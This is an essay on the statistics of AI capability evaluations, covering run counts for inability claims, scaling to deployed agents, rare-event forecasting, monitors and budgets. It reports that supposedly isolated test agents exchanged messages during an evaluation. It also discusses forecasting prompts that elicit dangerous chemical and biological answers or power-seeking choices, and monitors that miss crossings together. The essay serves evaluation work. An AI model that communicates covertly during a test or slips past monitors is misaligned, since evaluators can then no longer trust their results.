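If the developer has already done 40 clean runs with an earlier model and considers them as informative as new ones, the exponent becomes $n + 41$, so 18 new runs are enough. A more cautious developer could count each earlier run as half a run and would then need 38 new runs.

The earlier runs may not be comparable to the new model's. If 10% of the new model's runs cross, there is a 0.2% chance that none of 58 new runs will. The chance rises to 1.8% with the cautious developer's 38 runs, and to 15% with 18. Discounting the earlier runs reduces their influence, but it still assumes that they count as evidence of a low crossing rate in the new model.

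Inability claims based on one model's runs often may not hold for a better model, which can make discoveries that were out of reach for the old one. For example, when Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Harness on household tasks, any number of runs with GPT-5.4 nano would have been misleading about what GPT-5.6 Luna could do.

Evidence from earlier runs is safer to use when their conditions made crossing the threshold more likely. If a stronger model stayed below the threshold on longer streams of tasks chosen to teach the skill, that supports an inability claim about a weaker model in ordinary use. Anthropic used an informal version of this reasoning when it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 lacked CB-2 capability, based partly on its similarity to another model.

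A prior can also concern specific rates. Kaur starts with the odds between a high rate $p_1$ and a lower one $p_2$ and multiplies them by

$$\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^n$$

after $n$ clean trials. With 59 clean runs, a crossing rate of 5% becomes about 21 times less likely relative to a rate of zero, but only 4.6 times less likely relative to a rate of 2.5%. It would take 116 clean runs to reduce the odds between 5% and 2.5% by a factor of 20. The same runs can therefore be strong evidence that a capability isn't common and weak evidence about exactly how rare it is.

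Since people will disagree about the prior, developers should also report the result from the new runs alone. With only the 18 clean runs, the crossing rate could still be as high as 15%. Readers can then see how much of the claim depends on the 40 earlier runs and decide whether to include them.

### Matching claims to runs

The numbers below are for 95% confidence and assume independent runs on streams from the source named in the claim. Unless the table says otherwise, they also assume that the test detects every crossing.

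| Claim | Runs needed | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| This setup can acquire the capability | 1 | The run crosses, and further tests confirm it |
| This frozen snapshot is below the threshold | No new runs | Repeated tests of the snapshot stay below it, and the agent writes nothing more to memory |
| Fewer than half of runs cross | 5 | No run crosses |
| At most a third of runs cross | 8 | No run crosses |
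| At most 10% of runs cross | 29 | No run crosses |
| At most 5% of runs cross | 59 | No run crosses |
| At most 5%, with a test that detects 80% of crossings | 74 | The test detects no crossing |
| At most 5%, with one crossing allowed in advance | 93 | No more than one run crosses |
| At most 5%, using the margin | 8 | The average is at least 3.19 standard deviations below the threshold, and scores follow a bell curve |
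| At most 1% of runs cross | 299 | No run crosses |
| At most 0.1% of runs cross | 2,995 | No run crosses |
| No run will ever cross | No number is enough | The developer needs an argument that doesn't rest on counting runs |

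## From test runs to many deployed agents

A claim that at most 5% of runs cross the threshold is fairly reassuring about one agent. But a developer who deploys a hundred agents, each building up its own memory, could still expect up to five of them to acquire the dangerous capability even if the claim is true. If one such agent is enough to cause serious harm, the claim has to cover the most capable agent in the group.

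Suppose $N$ deployed agents have independent histories and each crosses with probability $p$. The chance that at least one crosses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $N = 1{,}000$, ten agents cross on average, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000.

After $n$ clean test runs, the zero-crossings bound still allows any $p$ up to $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. With that value in the formula, the upper limit on the chance of any crossing among the deployed agents is $1 - 0.05^{N/n}$. To bring this limit down to 5%, the developer needs

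$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\,N \approx 58.4\,N.$$

| Agents deployed | Chance of any crossing if $p$ = 1% | Chance if $p$ = 0.1% | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 59 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 585 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 5,841 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 58,404 |

If a developer has as many clean test runs as deployed agents, the chance of a crossing among those agents could still be as high as 95%.

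Some claims are no harder to support when more agents are deployed. Showing that at most 1% of agents cross takes 299 clean runs, whether the developer deploys ten agents or ten million. That limit may be enough for a harm like petty fraud, which grows with the number of capable agents.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. If a system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, even though the limit seems extremely strict for a single aircraft.

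Testing can't show that software is this reliable. In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gave the example of a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

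Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a thousand clean hours, the chance of another thousand clean hours is therefore only 50%. If we count runs instead of hours, a developer needs 19 clean test runs per deployed agent for a 95% chance that no agent crosses, or 1,900 runs for a hundred agents. This is fewer than the 5,841 from the earlier calculation because the rule averages over the possible crossing rates, while that calculation has to hold for every rate. But 1,900 is still more than all of Zeng and colleagues' runs combined.

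Later writers have questioned how far this pessimism extends. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their main message but say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. They add that faster computers have made far more testing practical, so the trustworthiness of the test set-up now matters more. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) points out that engineers can sometimes prove a more modest version of an outlandish claim, and that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. That record shows that an unproven system can be safe, but the evidence became available only after the aircraft had flown.

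In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that the statistical methods are too optimistic. Most programs store information between executions, so the chance of failure can change each time. In one of their examples, a program that counts its own executions works 65,535 times in a row, then fails the next time because the counter overflows. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't give confidence that any of them will run for two hours.

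Treating a whole accumulation run as one trial answers the objection about stored information, since every run starts from the same initial memory. A single run of 70,000 executions would expose the faulty counter. The objection about duration still applies, because test runs that stop at task 500 don't show what happens on later tasks.

### Forecasting the best agent from fewer runs

A developer who can't do thousands of runs might try to predict how the best of many agents would score. In the GEPA example, true scores averaged 60.6% with a $\tau$ of 7.4 pp. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 100 agents would average about 79% and the best of 1,000 about 85%. But this prediction depends on the shape of the far upper tail, and most runs provide little information about it.

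*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a small set of prompts to the tail, the rare prompts most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model gives safe answers to a hundred versions of a dangerous question, and the developer wants to know whether any of 100,000 versions would get an unsafe one. The method estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that seems to fail may still have a small chance of working, so even failed prompts provide information about the tail.

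Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and estimates the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose one prompt in ten has an elicitation probability of at least 5%, and one in a hundred has at least 10%. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 3.00 and 2.30, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.77. The next two values are 1.77 and 1.36, which give forecasts of 17% for one prompt in a thousand and 26% for one in ten thousand.

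Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each question. They used as few as 100 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, although most of the probabilities were very small.

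They also fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, after transforming the probabilities in the same way. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. In estimating how many prompts exceed a given level, it was typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with 6 or 7 for the tail method. These errors are a good reason not to use a bell curve to predict the best of a thousand agents, even if it describes ordinary runs well.

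Another of their experiments is closer to a population of agents. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the model accumulated nothing from one question to the next, so the experiment didn't test how different histories affect an agent's behavior.

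The method suits prompts better than histories partly because prompts take less computation to test. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of a specific answer in a single pass through the model. For an agent, each data point would require a whole run plus repeated tests of its snapshots. Checking a forecast for 10,000 agents directly would take 10,000 runs.

The method also needs near misses. Like the margin method, it can't predict a sudden discovery that none of the test runs made, so it is more promising for a capability that grows gradually. An evaluator with 200 runs could check it by using the first 50 to forecast the best result among all 200.

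Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. They list the case where the sources differ as a question for later work.

### Longer deployments and different users

After 59 clean runs of 500 tasks each, as many as 5% of agents could still cross within 500 tasks. If the risk stayed the same for every 500 tasks, up to 40% could cross within 5,000. But the risk may change as memory builds up. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time needs even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it at each point of interest.

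Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found a risk that grows with memory. They first had an agent process 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Safety violations, such as leaking private information, increased over time, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the later emails were more sensitive.

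To separate the two effects, the researchers took snapshots after different numbers of tasks and gave each snapshot the same harmless requests. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if an agent without memory answered the request safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. These violations became more frequent as memory accumulated, even though nobody was attacking the agent. Leaking a patient's records is not a new capability, so the result doesn't show that threshold crossings become more likely over time. Zhu and colleagues' agents became less accurate over long histories, so the risk of a crossing could also fall.

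The model may also change during a long deployment. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory, some memory systems lost facts, but those that retrieve stored items were almost unaffected. So a developer who upgrades the model can give the new one months of accumulated skills that it never had in testing.

Deployed agents also get different work than test agents do. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Suppose 1% of a developer's customers are security consultants, whose agents cross with probability 20%, while the rest do ordinary office work and their agents cross with probability 0.01%. Among 1,000 deployed agents, the chance of at least one crossing is about 90%. A developer who tested only ordinary office work would predict 9.5%, even with enough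 runs to measure the crossing rate for that work exactly.

Drawing test streams from the real mix of customers helps, but a set of 59 streams has a 55% chance of including no consultant. If the developer knows such customers exist, testing their kind of work separately is better.

### Agents that share what they learn

The formula for $N$ agents assumes that their histories are independent. If agents share a memory or a skill library, one agent's discovery can reach all the others. With a crossing rate of 0.1%, one of a thousand separate agents would acquire the capability on average. If they all used one library and every discovery spread, there would be a 63% chance that all thousand acquired it.

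Sharing can also make a crossing more likely, because agents can combine partial discoveries. Suppose the capability needs two scripts, and each agent has a 1% chance of writing each one. If a hundred agents work separately, the chance that at least one agent writes both is about 1%. If they share their scripts, the chance that the group ends up with both is 40%.

Evaluators then have to test whole groups. To show with 95% confidence that a group of 100 agents has at most a 5% chance of crossing, they need 59 groups in which no agent crosses, or 5,900 agent histories. This is about the same as the 5,841 runs needed for 100 separate agents, but testing groups also covers the effects of sharing within a group.

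Agents' results can be dependent even if the agents never exchange anything. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the next leap day, when every copy fails at once. In the same way, someone might publish a guide to removing spreadsheet passwords, and thousands of agents could find it in the same week. However many test runs were completed before the guide was published, none would show an agent removing a password.

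Test runs may also be less separate than evaluators intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test. If sixty test agents formed six groups of ten that shared messages, the evaluator has only six independent results. If all six are clean, the upper limit on the share of such groups that would cross is 39%. An evaluator who counted sixty separate runs would instead report an upper limit of 4.9% on the share of agents that would cross.

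### Luck and deliberate search

Random test runs estimate how often agents acquire a capability by chance, but a person who wants the capability can make it much more common by copying an agent that has it. At a crossing rate of 1%, starting 299 agents gives a 95% chance that at least one crosses, and the person can then copy its stored state to as many agents as they like.

Someone who saves snapshots needs far fewer attempts. Suppose an agent must make one discovery in the first half of a run and another in the second, each with a 10% chance. The agent will make both in only one run in a hundred. Someone could instead repeat the first half until it succeeds, save a snapshot, and then repeat only the second half from there. On average, this takes ten attempts at each half, as much work as ten full runs.

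A low crossing rate on ordinary work therefore doesn't support a claim about misuse. Evaluators also have to search deliberately for the skill, by choosing tasks that teach it and building on the most promising snapshots. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, but can also miss behaviour if evaluators look in the wrong place. A successful search shows that someone could produce the behaviour on purpose, but doesn't measure how often it would happen by accident.

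### Noticing a crossing and erasing it

A developer might reasonably object that a rare crossing is tolerable if someone notices it in time. Stored state is easier to inspect and delete than what a model has learned in its weights. Among 1,000 agents with a 1% crossing rate, at least one crossing is nearly certain. If a monitor stopped 97% of crossings before they caused harm, the chance of at least one uncaught crossing would fall to 26%.

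Monitors can work well for some problems. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks what an agent has retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of memory-induced violations in two tests on new requests. But those figures don't include false alarms, and a newly learned dangerous skill may be harder to recognize than a leaked address.

Adding a second monitor might help much less than it appears to. If each monitor misses 3% of crossings independently, both miss only 0.09%, and the chance of an uncaught crossing falls to about 1%. If they miss the same crossings, the chance stays at 26%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two monitors built on the same language model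 could easily miss the same crossings too.

Regularly erasing all stored state also limits the risk, since it keeps each run within the length that evaluators tested. But every reset starts a new history. If 1,000 agents each do 5,000 tasks and are reset every 500 tasks, they go through 10,000 histories, so $N$ should be 10,000.

Deleting only the dangerous skill keeps the useful memories, but it may also leave memories derived from that skill. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these derived memories or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning. The developer also needs access to every copy of the stored state, which it is unlikely to have if users run the agents on their own computers.

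## Dividing a budget between runs, run length and repeated tests

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more runs, longer runs and more tests of each snapshot.

When Ye and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini without memory, one pass through WebArena's 812 tasks cost about 25 dollars, and they expected memory to add very little. At that price, the 59 runs needed to claim that at most 5% of runs cross would cost about 1,475 dollars, plus the cost of the tests. The 267 SCUBA tasks cost 29 dollars, which is about 11 cents per task, compared with 3 cents on WebArena.

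Terminal-Bench takes far more compute because every task is a long session in its own isolated system. Zeng and colleagues report about 43 million tokens for one run, so 59 runs would use about 2.5 billion tokens before any testing. Testing a final snapshot eight times on the 53 test tasks adds 424 attempts per run, which may well take more compute than the run itself. A GEPA run on Terminal-Bench makes at most 128 scored attempts, so if all attempts take about the same compute, the eight tests take roughly three times as much as the run.

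### How often to test each run

Let $c_R$ be the cost of a run, $c_T$ the cost of one test of its final snapshot, and $B$ the budget. With $M$ tests per run, the developer can afford $B/(c_R + Mc_T)$ runs. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{(c_R + Mc_T)\left(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M\right)}{B}.$$

Multiplying out the top line gives two terms that depend on $M$. The term $Mc_T\tau^2$ grows as the developer adds tests, because they use up money for runs, while $c_R\sigma^2/M$ shrinks because the tests average out noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

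$$M = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_T} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}.$$

Repeated tests are therefore worth more when runs are expensive or tests are noisy, and less when the runs really differ.

Zeng and colleagues' results for GEPA on Terminal-Bench include two very different cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, $\tau$ was 6.0 pp and $\sigma$ was 3.6 pp. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $\tau$ was 1.5 pp and $\sigma$ was 4.0 pp. If a run costs as much as ten tests, the best number of tests per run is about two for Luna and about eight for DeepSeek. The table shows the standard deviation of the average for a budget worth 360 tests:

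| Tests per run | Runs | Luna | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.24 pp | 0.76 pp |
| 2 | 30 | 1.19 pp | 0.58 pp |
| 5 | 24 | 1.27 pp | 0.48 pp |
| 8 | 20 | 1.37 pp | 0.46 pp |
| 20 | 12 | 1.75 pp | 0.50 pp |

Being slightly off the best number of tests per run hardly matters. Five come close to the best result in both cases, which helps because a developer doesn't know $\tau$ until after the runs.

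A run is assumed to use ten times as much of the budget as a test, which would hold for a run of 500 tasks and a test of 50. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a GEPA run could make up to 2.4 times as many attempts as one test on Terminal-Bench and up to 18 times as many on ALFWorld. With a ratio of 2.4, the best number of tests per run falls to about one for Luna and four for DeepSeek.

The formula fails when the estimate of $\tau$ is zero, as it is for several methods on Terminal-Bench. The best $M$ is then infinite, which would mean spending the whole budget on testing a single run. A developer should therefore set a minimum number of runs, perhaps eight.

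### Telling two averages apart

A developer may want to know which of two memory designs makes an agent more capable on average. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that each design needs:

$$N \approx \frac{2\left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\left(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/M\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between the averages, and the two $z$ values are cut-off points of the bell curve. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, they are 1.96 and 0.84. The gaps in the table are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the margins in the nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed:

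| Benchmark | Gap of 1.2 pp, one test per run | Gap of 3.4 pp, one test per run | Gap of 6.6 pp, one test per run | Gap of 3.4 pp, many tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 runs | 5 runs | 2 runs | about 1 run |
| OfficeQA | 75 runs | 10 runs | 3 runs | about 5 runs |
| ALFWorld | 152 runs | 19 runs | 6 runs | about 9 runs |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 runs | 23 runs | 6 runs | about 3 runs |

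Repeated tests help most on Terminal-Bench. Each test has only 53 tasks, and an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails many of them, so the test noise is about 4 pp. Runs typically differ by only 1 or 2 pp, so nearly all of the variance is test noise, which repeated tests reduce. On ALFWorld, runs differ by about 3 pp, and repeating the tests does not reduce that difference.

The "1 run" figure for SpreadsheetBench does not justify doing only one, because the calculation uses a typical variance and treats it as known. For two methods with a $\tau$ of 7.4 pp, like GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld, detecting a gap of 3.4 pp would take 75 runs each, even with unlimited tests.

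Evidence can build up slowly as runs are added. When Ye and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with no memory, using three runs each, the gain was 1.5 percentage points, and the chance of a gap at least that large if memory made no difference was 23%. With six runs each, the gain was 1.4 points and that chance fell to 7%, still above the usual 5% cut-off.

### Repeated tests in an inability claim

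Repeated tests do not reduce the number of runs needed to support a claim that few runs cross the threshold, because a hundred tests of one snapshot still cover only one run's history. Extra tests help only by catching crossings that a single test would miss.

In the earlier example, where noise makes one test miss 20% of crossings, the 5% claim needs 74 clean runs with one test each, 61 with two or 59 with three. If a run uses as much of the budget as ten tests, the totals are equivalent to 814, 732 and 767 tests, so testing each run twice uses the least.

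### More runs or longer runs

Short runs use less of the budget, but they can understate how far agents will eventually diverge. Zeng and colleagues' runs grew further apart over successive rounds. If the variance between runs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as in a random walk, a $\tau$ of 2 pp after 100 tasks becomes 4.5 pp after 500.

Short runs can also miss late crossings. A budget of 29,500 tasks covers 59 runs of 500 tasks or 295 runs of 100. If the chance of crossing is the same in every stretch of 100 tasks, the two choices are equally good. If all 295 short runs were clean, they would show that at most 1% of agents cross within 100 tasks, and therefore at most 5% within 500. But an agent may need to build up other skills before it can learn the dangerous one. If no agent crosses before task 300, all 295 short runs will be clean even if half of all agents cross by task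 500.

Each test run should be at least as long as the period in the claim. To check whether that period is long enough to reveal most of the divergence, the developer can test snapshots of every run after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tasks and estimate $\tau$ at each point. If $\tau$ or the best score is still rising at task 500, the results may not hold at task 1,000.

### Stopping early

When the plan allows no crossings, one confirmed crossing is enough to reject the inability claim, so the developer can cancel the remaining runs. If 10% of runs cross, a developer who planned 59 runs would stop after ten on average. If 1% cross, the average is 45. If none cross, the developer still has to complete all 59.

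Stopping early doesn't make a false claim more likely, because it can only lead to rejecting the claim. But it does distort the estimate of how common crossings are. If the true rate is 10% and a developer stops at the first crossing, dividing one by the number of runs gives an estimate that averages about 26%. A developer who wants to know the rate should complete all the planned runs.

Testing snapshots during a run can also save money, because an agent that crosses the threshold by task 100 doesn't have to finish the other 400 tasks. The developer needs these tests anyway, since the claim covers every point in the run.

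A less noisy measure could help decide which snapshots to test more. In a preliminary analysis with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zeng and colleagues measured how often an agent could see the error messages from the commands it used to check its own work. The noise variance of this measure was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of passing or failing the task. It can't replace the capability test, because it describes a habit, and an agent with good habits may still fail the task.

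### Restarting from promising snapshots

If crossings are rare, most ordinary runs never come close to one. *Multilevel splitting* uses more of the budget on the runs that do. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), such techniques were introduced in the 1950s by Kahn and Harris, and by Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, to study the passage of particles and the shapes of polymer molecules. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the basic version. The researcher starts many simulations, makes several copies of each one that reaches an intermediate level, and lets the copies continue independently.

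The same idea could work for the office agent and its password script. An evaluator runs 100 agents up to task 250, the halfway point, and finds that ten have saved a script that reads the raw contents of spreadsheet files. These ten seem more likely to learn to remove passwords. The evaluator has the budget for 100 runs through the second half of the tasks, and uses 80 of them on copies of the ten agents, eight copies each. The other 20 runs continue from agents chosen at random from the remaining 90.

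| Agent at task 250 | Share of runs | Second halves | Weight of each | Crossings | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the file-reading script | 10% | 80 | 0.125% | 6 | 0.75% |
| Doesn't have it | 90% | 20 | 4.5% | 0 | 0% |

The estimated crossing rate is 0.75%. An evaluator who forgot the weights would count six crossings in 100 second halves and report 6%, eight times the estimate.

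The weights keep each group at its original share of the total. Eighty continuations at 0.125% add up to 10%, and 20 at 4.5% add up to 90%. Extra copies make the estimate for a group more precise without making the group count for more. The overall estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. It stays unbiased, though less precise, even if the evaluator misjudges which agents are promising.

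Splitting can save many runs. Suppose 10% of agents have the file-reading script at task 250, 8% of those go on to cross, and none of the others do, so the true rate is 0.8%. A hundred ordinary runs would have a 45% chance of including no crossing. With the budget for those hundred runs, splitting would give an estimate about as precise as one from 530 ordinary runs.

That comparison assumes that the chance events that decide an agent's outcome happen after task 250. If the outcome is already settled by then, all eight copies will end the same way. As with replays, each copy needs its own random draws and files, and here it also needs its own remaining tasks.

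Splitting is less useful for proving an inability claim. When no simulation reaches the next level, the algorithm in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) returns an estimate of zero, which is not an upper limit. If none of the 100 second halves had ended in a crossing, the overall crossing rate could still be more than 12%, because the 20 unpromising ones stand for 90% of all runs. A hundred ordinary runs without a crossing would reduce the limit to 3%. Splitting does better only if the evaluator can show that no agent gets to the password script without the file-reading script. The limit would then be about 0.8%, provided that the copies behave like independent runs.

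### Splitting with language models

Researchers have recently started to use splitting on language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy half-written answers. Their method pauses a set of answers at fixed points and uses the model's internal activations to group them by how likely they seem to end in, say, a toxic story. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations and adjusts the weights, as in the spreadsheet example. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped.

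Two other papers use related methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the chances of passing each of a series of rising score levels, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) collects prompts and responses of increasing severity without access to the model's internals. All three papers study a model's responses, and nobody appears to have applied splitting to the memory and skills that an agent builds up over many tasks.

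The closest method for agents, by Phuong and colleagues, divides a dangerous task into milestones. Evaluators put the agent at the start of each milestone by hand and record whether it reaches the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what an evaluator can claim if every attempt fails. With four milestones and ten failures at each, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same evidence supports this claim for only ten attempts. An agent that saves its working scripts keeps much of its progress, so the smaller number is safer to use.

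Both figures also assume that a deployed agent never has a better chance at a milestone than the agent in the prepared test, whatever it has stored. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check this, and that it isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose one run in ten produces an agent that passes both of two milestones, and the other nine produce agents that pass neither. Separate tests with fresh agents would find a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying the rates would give 1%, although the true rate of passing both is 10%. Splitting avoids this mistake because each continuation starts from a state that an agent actually reached.

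### A worked plan

A developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the office agent's runs reach 40% on the security test within 500 tasks. The agent usually scores around 10%. At WebArena prices, a run costs about $15 and a 50-task test about $1.50.

The developer begins with eight pilot runs to estimate $\tau$ and $\sigma$ and to see whether scores jump. The pilot runs don't count towards the claim, because the developer may change the plan after seeing them. Before the main runs, the developer writes down the threshold, the number of runs and the rule for what counts as a crossing.

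The developer tests each run twice after every 100 tasks. If either score reaches 30%, the developer tests that snapshot ten more times and counts a crossing if the average of those ten scores is above 35%. The margin below 40% makes it unlikely that noise will hide a real crossing, and leaving the first two scores out of the average keeps a single lucky score from counting as a crossing.

To check the rule, the developer hides a harmless skill in the memories of 20 agents, as described earlier. If the rule catches all 20, the developer can be 97.5% confident that it catches at least 83% of such agents. Assuming an 83% detection rate and using 97.5% confidence for the main runs too, the developer needs 87 clean runs, each on a new task stream. The check and the main runs each carry a 2.5% risk of error, so the combined risk is at most 5%.

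| Step | What the developer does | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 8 runs, with four tests of each of five snapshots | 360 |
| Hidden skill | 20 agents, with 12 tests each | 360 |
| Main runs | 87 runs, with two tests of each of five snapshots | 2,610 |
| Longer runs | 5 runs of 1,000 tasks, with two tests of each of ten snapshots | 300 |
| Restarts | 50 continuations of 250 tasks from the most promising snapshots, with four tests each | 675 |
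| Total | | 4,305 |

The developer does the main runs in batches of ten and stops at the first confirmed crossing. The longer runs and restarts don't count towards the 87. The developer uses them to look for problems that the main runs might not reveal, and has to report any crossing that occurs in them.

Under this strict plan, the developer will fail to support a true claim 58% of the time if 1% of runs cross and the rule catches every crossing. A developer who expects a crossing rate near 1% should plan for more runs and allow one or two crossings from the start. The plan is also cheap only because it uses GPT-5-mini, and would cost about 86,000 dollars with a model that costs 20 times as much per task.

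### What to report

Ye and colleagues recommend reporting results from several runs and several random task orders. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing estimates of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ next to the scores. Readers of an inability claim need both, along with enough detail to redo the calculation:

- the model, the memory design, the starting memory and the tools
- the exact claim, and which parts of the plan the developer fixed before the first run
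- where the tasks came from, how long each run was, and whether each run had its own stream
- how many independent runs the developer started, finished and left out, and why
- anything the runs shared, such as memory, messages or files
- when the developer took snapshots, and how many times each one was up for testing
- the highest score of every run, including the unremarkable ones
- the estimates of $\tau$ and $\sigma$ with their intervals, including any estimate of $\tau^2$ that came out negative
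- the share of hidden skills that the tests caught
- the origin and weight of every restarted run
- the total cost, so that others can judge whether they could repeat the work
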